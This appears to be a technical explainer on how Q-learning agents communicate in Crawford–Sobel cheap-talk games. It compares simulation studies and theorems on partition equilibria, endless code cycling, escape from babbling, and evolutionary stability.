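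The most common strategies also form exact equilibria at each of the biases that Condorelli and Furlan illustrate (0, 0.025, 0.075, 0.175 and 0.375). When they identify which equilibrium a set of runs has reached, they count only runs in which both players choose suboptimally less than 1% of the time in every situation. This makes the identification more reliable, but the paper's clearest results therefore leave out the runs with more frequent suboptimal choices.

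### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, from 2023, concluded that the learners come close to the optimal equilibrium, the one with the highest average payoffs. The October 2024 abstract claims only that they come close to the optimal or second-best equilibrium, and only at intermediate biases. The weaker claim is the one to use, although the revised paper's conclusion still describes communication "at the level predicted by the most informative equilibrium".

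The change matters for equilibrium selection. Economists had largely agreed that the most informative equilibrium is the natural prediction in the uniform-quadratic game, and the theorem by Gordon and colleagues on repeated best response supports that view. Condorelli and Furlan now present their result as a caution against that consensus.

The description "best or second-best" is less informative at larger biases, because there are fewer partition equilibria. For biases between 0.1 and 0.15 there are four, so reaching one of the top two is informative. Between 0.15 and 0.2 there are three. Between 0.2 and 0.3 there are only two, and the second-best is babbling, so any partition equilibrium would fit the description. In that last range, the informative result is the separate finding that the learners do better than babbling.

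The second-best outcome may also be closer to the standard theory than it appears. For biases between 0.1 and 0.15, the most informative equilibrium of the continuous game has a single cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3. On the grid, that cutoff separates 0 and 0.2 from all higher states, which is the second-best code. For biases between 0.15 and 0.2, the continuous cutoff separates 0 from the other grid states, which is again the second-best code. In each case, the better equilibrium exists only because the grid has no states in the gaps for the sender to imitate.

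The "no incentive to separate" criterion from the previous section has the same problem. It picks out a single equilibrium on the continuum, but at $b = 0.14$ both the best and the second-best equilibrium on this grid satisfy it, so we cannot test the criterion by seeing which of the two the learners reach. Sémirat and Forges's theorem on better replies applies to finite grids and predicts the best equilibrium, but only when play begins with full revelation, whereas Condorelli and Furlan's learners begin with arbitrary estimates.

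According to the revised paper, simple reinforcement learning fits human behaviour poorly in this game. People in laboratory experiments usually reveal more information than the most informative equilibrium allows, whereas these learners reveal at most that amount.

### Changing the game

Condorelli and Furlan varied most parts of the game while keeping the learning settings fixed.

With nine messages for six states, learning is slower, but the outcome is much the same. The sender stops using the extra messages, and the receiver's replies to them give the sender no reason to start using them again. This is reassuring because the previous section showed that a code's stability can depend on those replies. With three messages, the learners tend to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three messages permit. The limit makes no difference once the bias passes 0.1, since no equilibrium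 then needs more than three, and the runs are less noisy because there is less to learn.

Giving the receiver 21 actions instead of 11 changes little. With nine actions, the receiver can no longer play most of the group averages exactly. For example, the average of {0.2, 0.4} is 0.3, but the closest available action is 0.25. The main conclusions still hold with nine actions, but the benchmark equilibrium is slightly different.

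The number of states matters more for interpretation, because it moves the points at which equilibria disappear.

| Number of states | Full revelation possible up to | Only babbling above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.0625 | 0.281 |
| Continuum | 0 | 0.25 |

With three states and with nine, the learners again communicate at roughly the level that the equilibria for that number of states allow. Outcomes are noisier with nine states, and convergence is the weakest among the variants with different numbers of states. The two tables now have 81 and 153 entries instead of 36 and 66, so with the same cooling schedule each entry gets fewer visits before exploration ends.

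Condorelli and Furlan got similar results with absolute losses, under which doubling an error doubles the loss, and with fourth-power losses, under which doubling an error multiplies the loss by sixteen. They suspect that communication doesn't depend on the curvature of the losses or on the bias being upward, but they did not run the cases that would test this, because it is hard to find the right equilibrium for comparison.

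They also made high states more likely than low ones, and then the reverse. Communication again came close to the most favourable benchmark, except that the receiver did worse than under babbling when low states were more likely. They have no convincing explanation for this.

### What so small a grid can establish

In the simulations, two untrained learners with different goals move beyond babbling without reasoning about each other. They do so with about a hundred numbers and no model of the other player. The result isn't luck, since it holds over 1,000 runs at each bias and under most changes to the game.

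The experiment shows much less about codes with many short intervals. At $b = 0.01$ the continuous game has an equilibrium with seven intervals, the shortest only about 0.02 long. A six-state grid cannot represent that code, and honesty is an equilibrium on the grid at that bias, so the learners face an easier problem. The experiment therefore tests whether learners can find codes with a few groups, not whether they can find the finer codes that a small bias permits. The extra noise with nine states is a reason to doubt that they can. A grid of 100 states would need 10,000 table entries for the sender and 19,900 for the receiver, and it is unclear whether longer exploration would make up for that.

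The simulations also do not prove convergence, even on the grid. Exploration decays in every run, so they show only where the learners settle when they are made to explore less and less. A learner that had to keep exploring, perhaps because its environment kept changing, might behave differently.

Some later work treats the question as more settled than this. In a survey of the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán identifies $b$ with the misalignment between two agents' reward functions and writes that such agents end up at the coarse partition. Crawford and Sobel's theorem supports this as a description of equilibrium, but the claim that learners get there rests on evidence like Condorelli and Furlan's, since the survey reports no new simulation of the game.

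No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026, though attempting one would not be difficult. Condorelli and Furlan released their code, and its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *rl_cheap_talk*, describes programs that anyone can run with a different number of states, bias, loss function or distribution. The entry lists no forks, so nobody had made a public copy on the hosting site to build on.

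*Truthful AI Advisors*, one of the closest extensions, uses language models as senders and compares them with the most informative partition equilibrium. One part of the test uses 200 states at each of four positive biases. The benchmark uses that partition as an upper limit, so a sender that conveys more is revealing too much for any partition equilibrium. A sender with fewer groups isn't necessarily failing, since it may be playing a less informative equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan's learners are a good example of why the benchmark needs to allow for this.

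Calvano and colleagues stay closer to the original experiment, but their Q-learning sender faces a receiver who always replies optimally. In their analysis, the code never settles if the bias is upward, even though one might expect such a receiver to make it settle sooner.

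## Why can a learning sender keep changing its messages without end?

A Q-learning sender with an upward bias can keep changing its code because nearly every code it might settle on leaves a spare message. Exploration gives that message a meaning, and in some states the sender then prefers it to the message it had been using. Calvano and colleagues built a proof on this idea and ran simulations in which the code never stopped changing. Their paper is a preprint from February 2026, and the University of Waterloo's repository lists it as unreviewed.

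In the model, only the sender learns, while the receiver always knows the current code and replies optimally. The code keeps changing because the receiver reinterprets messages so quickly.

### Two theorems that rule out settling down

The sender's temperature and its small probability $\varepsilon$ of sending a random message may fall over time, but both stay above a positive floor, so the sender never stops experimenting. There are as many messages as states.

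Theorem 1 covers runs that converge. If the sender's probabilities settle on one policy, that policy is close to an equilibrium of the game, and lowering the two floors brings it arbitrarily close. This is because the sender's estimates stop changing only when each one equals the payoff its message currently earns. At a low temperature, the sender then puts nearly all its probability on the messages with the highest payoffs, so its policy is almost a best reply, while the receiver always plays an exact best reply.

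Theorem 4 covers the biased game. With $K$ evenly spaced states, it applies when

$$b > \frac{1}{2(K-1)},$$

which is half the gap between neighbouring states. Up to that point full revelation is still an equilibrium. The threshold is 0.1 with six states and 0.025 with 21. Above it, according to the theorem, the probability that a run settles near any equilibrium is zero, whatever policy the sender starts with.

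Together, the theorems imply that play never stops changing, because a run that converged would have to end near an equilibrium, and no run ends near one. The theorems don't establish whether the change is a regular cycle or irregular, or whether it involves most of the states or only a few.

### What an unused message comes to mean

In the two-interval equilibrium at $b = 0.1$, the sender uses message A for states below 0.3 and message B for the rest, and the receiver answers A with 0.15 and B with 0.65. We now add a message C that the sender sends only when exploring.

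The sender is equally likely to explore in every state, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from hearing C, and its best reply is the average of all states, 0.5. This requires random exploration to produce C much more often than the softmax rule's own mistakes do, since those mistakes come mostly from the states where the sender loses least by making them. Calvano and colleagues' assumptions guarantee that this condition holds.

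In state 0.35, the sender wants an action of 0.45. Message B leads to an action of 0.65 and a payoff of −0.04, while message C would lead to an action of 0.5 and a payoff of −0.0025. Each time the sender tries C in this state, its estimate of C's payoff rises towards −0.0025, and eventually it prefers C.

The same holds for every state in which the sender's ideal action is closer to 0.5 than to 0.15 or 0.65. These ideal actions lie between the halfway points, 0.325 and 0.575. Subtracting the bias gives states between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of the whole range. As the sender starts using C in these states, C becomes informative. The states average 0.35, so the receiver lowers its reply to C from 0.5 to 0.35, and the sender no longer gets the reply of 0.5 that led it to use C.

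### From one disturbance to a cycle

A simplified sender lets us work out what happens next by hand. In each update, it switches to the best of the three messages in every state at once. The receiver then answers each used message with that message's new average, and any unused message with 0.5.

| Update | States using A | States using C | States using B | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
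| 0 | 0 to 0.30 | none | 0.30 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.37 | 0.37 to 1 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.026 |
| 6 | none | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.014 |

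From update 1 to update 6, the bias has the same effect as under repeated best response. Low states imitate the states above them, and both cutoffs fall until no state chooses A. In Gordon and colleagues' model, A would then stay unused and the players would settle at a cutoff of 0.3, because the receiver attributes an unused bottom message to state 0 and no state wants the action 0. Here the receiver gets A only when it is sent by accident, and responds with 0.5. The middle states then start sending A, so A and C have swapped places. Over the next six updates, C falls out of use in the same way and returns in the middle, which puts A back at the bottom.

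The two processes differ only in how the receiver interprets an unused message, and that difference is enough to make one cycle while the other converges.

### When every message is in use

The sender could avoid leaving any message unused by treating several messages as synonyms. Suppose it uses both B and C for the states above 0.3, choosing between them with equal probability, and the receiver answers both with 0.65. No message gets the reply 0.5 any more, so the argument above doesn't apply. But Calvano and colleagues show that the synonyms are unstable.

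Suppose the sender starts by chance to send B 55% of the time in the upper half of these states and 45% of the time in the lower half, and C otherwise. The average state in which it sends B rises to 0.6675, and the average for C falls to 0.6325. Once the receiver adjusts, which it does at once, the sender prefers B in states above 0.55 and C in states from 0.3 to 0.55, which strengthens the difference that chance created. If the sender followed these preferences fully, the replies would move apart to 0.775 and 0.425, and the players would again have three messages with different meanings.

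Softmax choice works against this, since it pulls messages with similar estimates back towards equal use. The pull is weak at low temperatures. For small $\varepsilon$, a chance difference grows if

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid m) > \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where the left side is the variance of the states that share the messages and $\tau$ is the temperature. The variance of the states from 0.3 to 1 is about 0.041. In the simulations the temperature falls to 0.0001, so the condition holds with a great deal of room. Even two neighbouring states on a grid of 21 have a variance of 0.0006.

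The appendix derives this condition using an unbiased sender's payoffs, then applies it to a biased sender. Including the bias gives the same condition for any group of two or more states, because the bias shifts the sender's ideal action by the same amount in every state.

### The proof and a possible exception

The proof of Theorem 4 combines these arguments. Above the threshold, full revelation is not an equilibrium, so some states must share a message. In an equilibrium without synonyms, at least one message is then unused. The receiver replies to that message with an action near 0.5, so the sender gains by switching to it in a state near $0.5 - b$. If the sender is exactly indifferent in that state, the softmax rule makes it use both messages equally, which creates synonyms. These synonyms then split, as described above. Calvano and colleagues also add random noise to the sender's payoffs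 so that the process can't stay balanced on an unstable policy by chance.

One step of this proof seems unjustified. Calvano and colleagues say that above the threshold, every state must share its message with another state. But on the six-state grid at $b = 0.12$, the groups {0}, {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.8, 1} form an equilibrium in which state 0 has its own message.

Synonyms behave differently when only one state uses them. If the sender in state 0 spreads its choices evenly over four of the six messages, and each of the other groups uses one message, then every message is in use. Given any of the four synonyms, the state has almost no variance, so the splitting argument doesn't apply. Exploration pulls the replies to these messages slightly above 0, and it has less effect on a message that state 0 uses more often. The sender in state 0 wants a reply of 0.12, so it does slightly better with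 whichever synonym it has been using less, which evens out the probabilities again. By this reasoning the code is stable, and a learner could settle there.

Theorem 4 therefore appears to need an exception for equilibria in which state 0 stands alone. With 21 states, separating state 0 from all the others is an equilibrium for biases between 0.2125 and 0.2625, and that range narrows as the grid gets finer. At smaller biases there are other equilibria of this kind with more groups. Even where such an equilibrium exists, learners may seldom reach it, since one state must occupy every spare message while other states compete for them.

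The problem largely does not arise in the simulations that Calvano and colleagues describe. At $b = 0.2$, no partition equilibrium on their grid puts state 0 in a group of its own. At $b = 0.1$, only one does, with groups of one, seven and 13 states. In two of the states, the sender is exactly indifferent between neighbouring messages, so a slightly larger bias would destroy this equilibrium.

### The simulated cycle

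Calvano and colleagues simulated games with 21 states and 21 messages, using biases of 0.1 and 0.2. They averaged payoffs over 1,000 runs of 10 million rounds each. The learning rate is 0.05 throughout, and the sender picks a random message with probability 0.001. Even if the temperature starts at 1, the highest value the model allows, it reaches its floor after about 92,000 rounds. The sender is therefore at the lowest temperature for about 99% of each run, so the cycling can't be left over from early experimentation.

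The theorems assume that the learning rate shrinks towards zero and that the temperature is small compared with the square of the exploration probability. The simulations instead use a constant learning rate and a temperature 100 times as large as that square. Every run still ended in cycling, so the endless change doesn't seem to depend on either assumption. A constant learning rate would keep a learner's estimates fluctuating a little even around a stable code, but Calvano and colleagues look for much larger changes. To picture the cycle, they average the policy over the last 500 rounds in which at least one message probability changed by more than 0.2.

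At the top of the range, the sender pools states into one or more stable groups. Below a cutoff, the code keeps changing. In each of these lower states, the sender learns to imitate at least one higher state. When lower states come to share a state's message, the sender in that state switches to a message used further up. Eventually the sender no longer regularly uses the message it once sent in the lowest state. The receiver's reply to that message drifts to 0.5, so the sender adopts it in states near the middle, which separates them from the lower states that had joined them. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator", and the three-message example above is a small version of it.

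The group of states at the top is stable once it is large enough that the sender doesn't gain by adding the next state down. Suppose the state just below a top group of $n$ states has its own message. The action is then $b$ lower than the sender wants. With the group's message, the action would be $0.025(n+1)$ above the state, on a grid with gaps of 0.05. The sender stops gaining from the switch once that amount reaches $2b$, which takes seven states at $b = 0.1$ and 15 at $b = 0.2$. Below the group, there is always a next state up that is worth imitating.

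### How both players beat the best equilibrium

In the simulations, both players' average payoffs are always higher than in the best equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues measure the difference as a share of the equilibrium loss. They calculate each run's expected payoff from its final policy and then average over runs, which end at different points in their cycles.

Because this receiver always replies optimally, the sender's average loss exceeds the receiver's by $b^2$, even outside equilibrium. Any information that reduces the receiver's loss therefore reduces the sender's by the same amount. The sender's percentage gain is smaller only because its equilibrium loss is larger.

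The next table compares the best partition on the 21-state grid with an idealised version of the simulated pattern. In the idealised version, the sender uses one message for a group of the highest states and reveals every state below it. The group is the smallest for which the sender has no incentive to send that message in any lower state.

| Bias | Groups in the best partition | Losses there (receiver, sender) | Losses in the idealised pattern (receiver, sender) |
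|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 7 and 13 states | 0.025, 0.035 | 0.003, 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 3 and 18 states | 0.058, 0.098 | 0.033, 0.073 |

These figures are calculations rather than simulation results, and they are optimistic because the cycling sender reveals the lower states only approximately. They do show where the extra information comes from. A partition equilibrium has to keep its lower groups coarse so that the sender has no incentive to exaggerate, whereas the learning sender exaggerates without ever making those groups permanently coarse. Even full revelation would leave the sender with a loss of $b^2$, so its gain over the best partition can't exceed 71% at $b = 0.1$ or 59% at $b = 0.2$.

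The three-message example has the same property on a smaller scale. Averaged over updates 1 to 6, the receiver's loss is 0.022, 29% less than in the two-interval equilibrium, and the sender's loss is 22% less.

This is consistent with Crawford and Sobel's theorem, which limits how much a sender can reveal when it has no reason to change its code in any state. The learning sender nearly always has such a reason. At update 1 in the example, the sender in state 0.2 wants 0.3. A gets it 0.11 and C would get it 0.35, so it switches to C, abandoning a code that revealed a lot. The game allows codes that are more informative than the equilibrium ones, such as full revelation, and the cycle passes through some of them without staying at any.

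Garrido-Merchán's discussion of commitment helps explain why the sender benefits. In the games he considers, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it before replying. A leader who can commit to a mixture of actions earns at least as much as in any equilibrium where both players move at once. In his example, committing raises the leader's payoff from 2 in equilibrium to 3.5. The Q-learning sender also moves first, since the receiver observes its current policy and replies before that policy changes.

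But the Q-learning sender simply moves towards whatever earned a higher payoff. A leader improving its strategy step by step would also take into account how each step changes the follower's reply. The general result about leaders therefore doesn't guarantee the Q-learning sender a higher payoff, and the evidence that it gets one comes from simulations. A sender who could commit would choose full revelation. The learner gets part of the way to full revelation because the receiver acts on its current code, but it falls short because it abandons each code as soon as exaggerating raises its payoff.

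Calvano and colleagues conclude that a rental platform whose interests differ from its hosts' could do better by leaving its price advice to a learning algorithm than by calculating the best equilibrium and playing it. The platform also wouldn't have to estimate demand. This seems right within the model, but it depends on hosts always knowing what today's messages mean.

### How much depends on the receiver

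A receiver who knew only how often each message had accompanied each state over the whole cycle would do much worse than one who kept track of how the sender was currently using the messages. In the three-message example, A refers to the lowest states for several updates and to middle states for the next several. A receiver who averaged over both periods could not tell them apart and would choose the same reply to A in each.

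Calvano and colleagues relax this assumption slightly in an appendix, where the receiver gradually adjusts its reply to each message towards the correct average and eventually adjusts much faster than the sender. The theorems still hold. The researchers conjecture that a receiver who adapts more slowly than the sender might end up with less information, but they did not simulate that case.

The treatment of unused messages also helps to explain why Condorelli and Furlan's two Q-learners settle down while Calvano and colleagues' sender does not. If a message last stood for low states, a Q-learning receiver keeps responding to it with a low action until enough accidental uses change its estimates. In Condorelli and Furlan's runs, exploration fades before that happens, so the message remains unattractive to the sender in middle states. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver always knows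 the sender's policy and so drops the old meaning at once, and the sender never stops exploring.

The proofs also depend on the sender keeping a separate estimate for each pair of state and message, so that it can change its message in state 0.35 without affecting its message in state 0.4. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an adjustment in one state usually changes its behaviour in others too. Calvano and colleagues think the same forces plausibly operate in more sophisticated learners, but their theorems don't cover such learners. They report similar results for senders that give some weight to future payoffs and for senders that choose the message with the highest estimate except when exploring, but both kinds still keep a separate estimate for each pair.

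## Can learning get stuck in babbling?

A Q-learning sender that starts out babbling will stop if its temperature falls far enough and the receiver reacts to small differences between messages. This holds even at biases where babbling is the only equilibrium. Evolutionary models mostly rule out babbling too, but their results cover only part of the Crawford–Sobel game.

### How babbling unravels

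Suppose first that there is no bias. On the six-state grid, the sender uses two messages, A and B, equally often in every state, and the receiver answers both with 0.5. The sender then happens to use B 60% of the time in state 1. The average state when the sender uses B rises to 0.516, the average for A falls to 0.483, and the receiver adjusts its replies.

In state 1, the sender now gets a payoff of −0.234 from B and −0.267 from A, so it learns to use B even more. In state 0, it gets −0.233 from A and −0.266 from B, so it learns to use A there, although its behaviour in that state had not changed before. Both changes push the receiver's two replies further apart, which increases the gains from using different messages in the two states.

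Calvano and colleagues give this argument for a sender that starts with exactly the payoff estimates that babbling produces. No message looks better than any other to such a sender, so one slightly raised estimate is enough to start the process.

### How informative the result is

Calvano and colleagues prove that when interests are aligned, any run that converges ends in a highly informative code, whatever policy the sender starts with. They measure payoff as the share of the babbling loss that the messages remove. This share can't fall below a bound that is 0.98 with 21 states and approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

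The proof shows that the equilibria a learner can settle near share three properties. Each message covers an unbroken run of states. The middle state shares its message with no other state, because an unused message leads to an action of 0.5, which is exactly what the sender wants there. Neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one state. Equilibrium alone would allow a difference of two, but the sender in the state at the edge of the larger group would then be indifferent between the two messages. The softmax rule would make the sender use both equally, which would shift the receiver's replies so that the sender prefers the smaller group's message.

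With 21 states, the least informative code that meets these conditions gives the middle state and its two neighbours a message each, and then has groups of two, three and four states on either side. Its payoff measure is 0.9805. (The proof of the bound assumes an odd number of states, so it doesn't cover the six-state grid, which has no middle state.)

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 million rounds from a babbling start. All converged, with final values between 0.980 and 0.995 and a median of 0.986. Another 1,000 runs started from full revelation and ended between 0.985 and 0.997, with a median of 0.995. Starting from babbling therefore lowered the median by about one percentage point. No run from either start ended in full revelation.

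The learner gets out of babbling easily, but early exploration may leave it stuck in a code that is slightly too coarse. When the sender often picks messages at random, the receiver discounts every message and moves its action towards 0.5. The sender compensates by exaggerating towards the nearer end of the range, so groups form at both ends, and they can survive after exploration has faded.

### Adding a bias

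The argument above relied on the sender wanting the receiver to know the state. A biased sender also wants the receiver to overestimate it. Even a large bias does not suppress a small correlation between messages and states. Calvano and colleagues don't calculate this, but it follows in a few lines from their equation for the average movement of the sender's policy.

Start from uniform babbling with $M$ messages, and let the sender use one of them with probability $(1+\delta_\theta)/M$ in state $\theta$, where every $\delta_\theta$ is small. The receiver's reply to that message is then about $1/2 + d$, with

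$$d = E\big[(\theta - \tfrac12)\,\delta_\theta\big].$$

In state $\theta$, the message pays the sender $2(\theta + b - \tfrac12)d$ more than the average message does. The policy equation rewards this advantage and, through the temperature $\tau$, pulls the probabilities back towards equality:

$$\dot\delta_\theta = 2(\theta + b - \tfrac12)\,d - \tau\,\delta_\theta.$$

To see how the reply moves, multiply by $\theta - \tfrac12$ and average over the states. The term with $b$ drops out because $\theta - \tfrac12$ averages zero, which leaves

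$$\dot d = \big(2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta) - \tau\big)\,d.$$

A small difference between replies therefore grows if the temperature is below twice the variance of the state, whatever the bias. (Random exploration with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the variance term by $1-\varepsilon$, which hardly matters at 0.001. The equation also measures time in units that depend on the temperature, so the sign of the rate matters more than its size.)

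The threshold matches the previous section's condition for synonyms to split apart. This agreement is a useful check because, under uniform babbling, all messages are synonyms for the whole range of states.

The bias makes the sender use the message with the higher reply more often, by the same amount in every state. The message therefore becomes more common but no more or less informative, at least while the differences are small.

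Above a bias of 0.2625, babbling is the only equilibrium on the 21-state grid, so a learner that left it would have no other equilibrium to settle at. Theorem 4 of the same paper rules out settling near any equilibrium at such biases, and the calculation shows how learning can fail to settle even near babbling.

What happens after the first small difference depends partly on the number of messages. In the continuous game at $b = 0.3$, babbling is again the only equilibrium. Suppose the simplified sender from the previous section has two messages, and B by chance leads to a slightly higher action than A. The sender wants an action above 0.5 in every state above 0.2, so it sends B in those states and A in the rest. The receiver's replies become 0.1 to A and 0.6 to B, and its average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.043. But the sender now prefers B in all states above 0.05, and after one more update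 it prefers B everywhere. Play then stays at babbling until another chance difference arises.

With a third message, the sender keeps cycling, as it did at $b = 0.1$, instead of returning to babbling. This is because it starts using the spare message in the lowest states before all information is lost. The receiver's loss keeps moving between about 0.035 and 0.065, always below the babbling loss. Calvano and colleagues simulated biases only up to 0.2, so it is still unknown whether a real Q-learner does as well at 0.3.

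### What can hold babbling in place

A high temperature can keep learning stuck in babbling. The threshold is 0.167 with a continuum of states, 0.183 with 21 states and 0.233 with six. Above the threshold, the sender chooses so nearly at random that small differences in payoff change its behaviour too little to sustain those differences. This phase would be short in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, because even from a starting temperature of 1, their cooling schedule passes 0.183 after about 17,000 rounds.

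Babbling can also persist when the receiver has few actions. The calculation assumed that the receiver adjusts its action to even a small change in the average state. If it must choose from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and always plays the best of these, it keeps playing 0.5 until the average state for some message moves by more than 0.05. The sender's early lean towards B in state 1 moved the average by only 0.016, so it would not change the receiver's action. All messages would still give the sender the same payoff, and the softmax rule would bring the sender back to using them equally.

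The sender's messages would have to depend much more strongly on the state to change this receiver's action. If the sender's use of B rises steadily with the state, it must send B more than 61% of the time in state 1 and less than 39% in state 0. With only three actions (0, 0.5 and 1), even a steady rise from 0% to 100% wouldn't be enough on the six-state grid. Noisy payoffs could still produce a strong dependence by chance, especially at a low temperature, where small errors in the estimates have large effects on choices.

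A receiver that explores is easier to move, because it tries neighbouring actions anyway and can shift gradually towards the better ones. If both sides are Q-learners with the softmax rule and the same temperature, a similar calculation shows that small differences grow when

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}{\tau} > 1,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the variance of the actions that the receiver tries while babbling. With a continuum of actions on an unlimited line, the second factor equals 1 and the earlier threshold returns.

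On Condorelli and Furlan's grid of six states and 11 actions, the condition holds for temperatures between about 0.001 and 0.17. Their learners start at 0.1 and, at the middle cooling rate, stay in this range for about 900,000 rounds. Below 0.001, the receiver almost always plays 0.5, so babbling becomes stable again. This would explain why their learners communicate when the game has an informative equilibrium, yet can settle when the bias is 0.375 and the game has none. But the calculation follows only the average movement of the estimates and leaves out the random fluctuations that a learning rate of 0.1 produces.

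### Is babbling evolutionarily stable?

Decades earlier, evolutionary game theorists asked whether a babbling population can resist a small group that communicates. Banerjee and Weibull (2000) call a strategy evolutionarily stable if it is a best reply to itself and does better against every other best reply to it than that reply does against itself. A neutrally stable strategy need only do at least as well in that comparison. A neutrally stable population may drift, but no small group of newcomers has an advantage that would let it take over.

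Karl Wärneryd's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Evolutionary Stability* (1993) applied these definitions to Lewis games with common interests. According to Pawlowitsch's *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (2006), Wärneryd showed that only perfect signalling systems are evolutionarily stable, and that they are also the only neutrally stable pure strategies. Babbling is not stable because newcomers can use an unused signal for a state that the others never recognise. These newcomers lose nothing when they meet babblers, and they understand each other.

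Restricting the analysis to pure strategies leaves out populations in which different people use different codes, and learners that choose their messages at random. Both behave, on average, like mixed strategies. Pawlowitsch extends the analysis to mixed strategies, where her conditions still rule out complete babbling but allow some partly uninformative codes.

One of her examples has three states and three signals. The sender uses two signals interchangeably for the first state and the third signal for both other states, so the receiver can identify only two of the three states correctly. The sender could use just one signal for the first state and use the other to distinguish the remaining two. But the receiver takes both signals to mean the first state, so a sender who used one of them for another state would gain nothing, and a receiver who reinterpreted it would do worse. Under the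 replicator dynamics, a population can stay near such a code indefinitely. Common interests are therefore enough to get evolution out of babbling, but they don't guarantee a perfect code.

For partly conflicting interests, the main result comes from *Evolutionary stability in games of communication* (Blume, Kim and Sobel, 1993) and concerns entry-resistant sets of strategies. If a few newcomers join any population in such a set and play best replies to the resulting mixture, the new population still belongs to the set, and no smaller set has this property. In games with partial common interest, babbling never belongs to an entry-resistant set, so newcomers of this kind can't lead a population from such a set back to babbling.

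"Partial common interest" is a demanding condition, however. Roughly, the states must divide into groups such that the sender always prefers the receiver to know the right group rather than believe a wrong one. There must also be no set of states from different groups such that, in every state in the set, the sender would gain if the receiver believed the state was in that set.

The two-interval code at $b = 0.1$ violates the second requirement. If the receiver knew only that the state was between 0.075 and 0.325, it would play 0.2. Every sender whose state is strictly inside that range prefers 0.2 to the action it gets under the code, which is 0.15 below the cutoff at 0.3 and 0.65 above it. Applying the theorem to this code therefore can't reject babbling in the Crawford–Sobel game.

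Blume (1996), in *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity*, studies that game with a different stability condition, under which one equilibrium may replace another even if only one side switches first. He finds that babbling is then unstable when interests are close enough. For example, at $b = 0.1$, a babbling receiver plays 0.5 whatever it hears, so senders can adopt the two-interval code without lowering their payoffs. Receivers then gain by acting on it. A return to babbling would require senders to send worse messages or receivers to ignore useful ones.

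But Blume acknowledges that he has no explicit dynamic, based on simple behavioural rules, that leads to the outcomes he calls stable. He assumes that players can recognise an equilibrium and coordinate on it, which seems reasonable for people in a laboratory but not for a Q-learner. Even people don't always learn to communicate. Blume recounts laboratory experiments with DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle in which messages had no prior meaning. When senders and receivers preferred different equilibria, both informative and uninformative ones emerged.

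These stability conditions also don't determine how long babbling lasts before a useful code appears, or whether a population would get close to such a code. In Blume's argument, senders lose nothing by switching but have no reason to do it. The learning calculation is more specific because a slight difference between messages gives the sender a reason to enlarge that difference, but it holds only near uniform babbling and depends on the temperature.

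### Falling back into babbling

A sender–receiver pair that ends in babbling may have left it earlier and returned. The two-message sender at $b = 0.3$ does this repeatedly. It starts communicating easily, but then exaggerates until it sends the higher message in every state, so the message no longer carries any information about the state.

A pair that never starts communicating may need a lower temperature or a receiver with finer actions. But a pair that keeps falling back into babbling may benefit from spare messages, as the three-message example suggests, and lowering the temperature further would only make the sender act more strictly on its incentive to exaggerate. When neural-network agents fail to communicate, as some have, one can't tell from their final payoffs alone which of these problems they had. One would have to measure the information in their messages throughout training,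 or start them from an informative code and see whether they keep it.

A slow receiver might also cause relapse. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the sender would overcorrect in response to outdated replies, which might make its cycles grow wider or collapse into babbling.

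## How do learning speed, exploration and foresight change the result?

Condorelli and Furlan's two Q-learners settle on partitions, while the Q-learning sender that Calvano and colleagues study cycles without end. The most likely reason is that the two designs treat the reply to an unused message differently. This explanation is inferred from the designs, since neither study tests their differences one at a time.

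| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Q-learner with 11 actions | Knows the current code and plays the exact average |
| States | 6 (3 and 9 in variants) | 21 |
| Exploration | Softmax only; temperature falls from 0.1 towards 0 | Softmax with a temperature floor of 0.0001, plus a random message with probability 0.001 |
| Reply to an unused message | Whatever the receiver last learned | About 0.5 |
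| End of a run | When choices stop changing | After 10 million rounds |

### Why the number of states is not enough

A sender can also cycle with six states, for example when $b = 0.175$ and the sender has three messages. This is one of the biases at which Condorelli and Furlan found exact equilibrium play. Both sides update as in the earlier three-message example, so the receiver answers any unused message with 0.5.

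| Update | States using A | States using C | States using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.2 | none | 0.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 2 | none | 0, 0.2 | 0.4 to 1 |

Update 2 is the starting code with A and C swapped, so the cycle repeats.

Now suppose the receiver remembers what A last meant. At update 1 the sender used A only in state 0, so the receiver answers A with 0. In state 0 the sender wants 0.175 and gets 0.1 from C, so it has no reason to return to A. The same is true in every other state, so the code doesn't change. The sender, bias and grid are the same in both cases, and only the receiver's reply to A differs.

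The receiver's reply to A also depends on the form of exploration. Under the softmax rule, a sender makes mistakes that lose little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot. If the receiver answers A with 0 and the temperature is 0.01, about 98% of the mistaken uses of A come from state 0, where the sender loses the least. A receiver who learns from these mistakes keeps answering A with 0. At Calvano and colleagues' lowest temperature, softmax mistakes of this size practically never happen, so random exploration determines what A means and the reply moves to 0.5.

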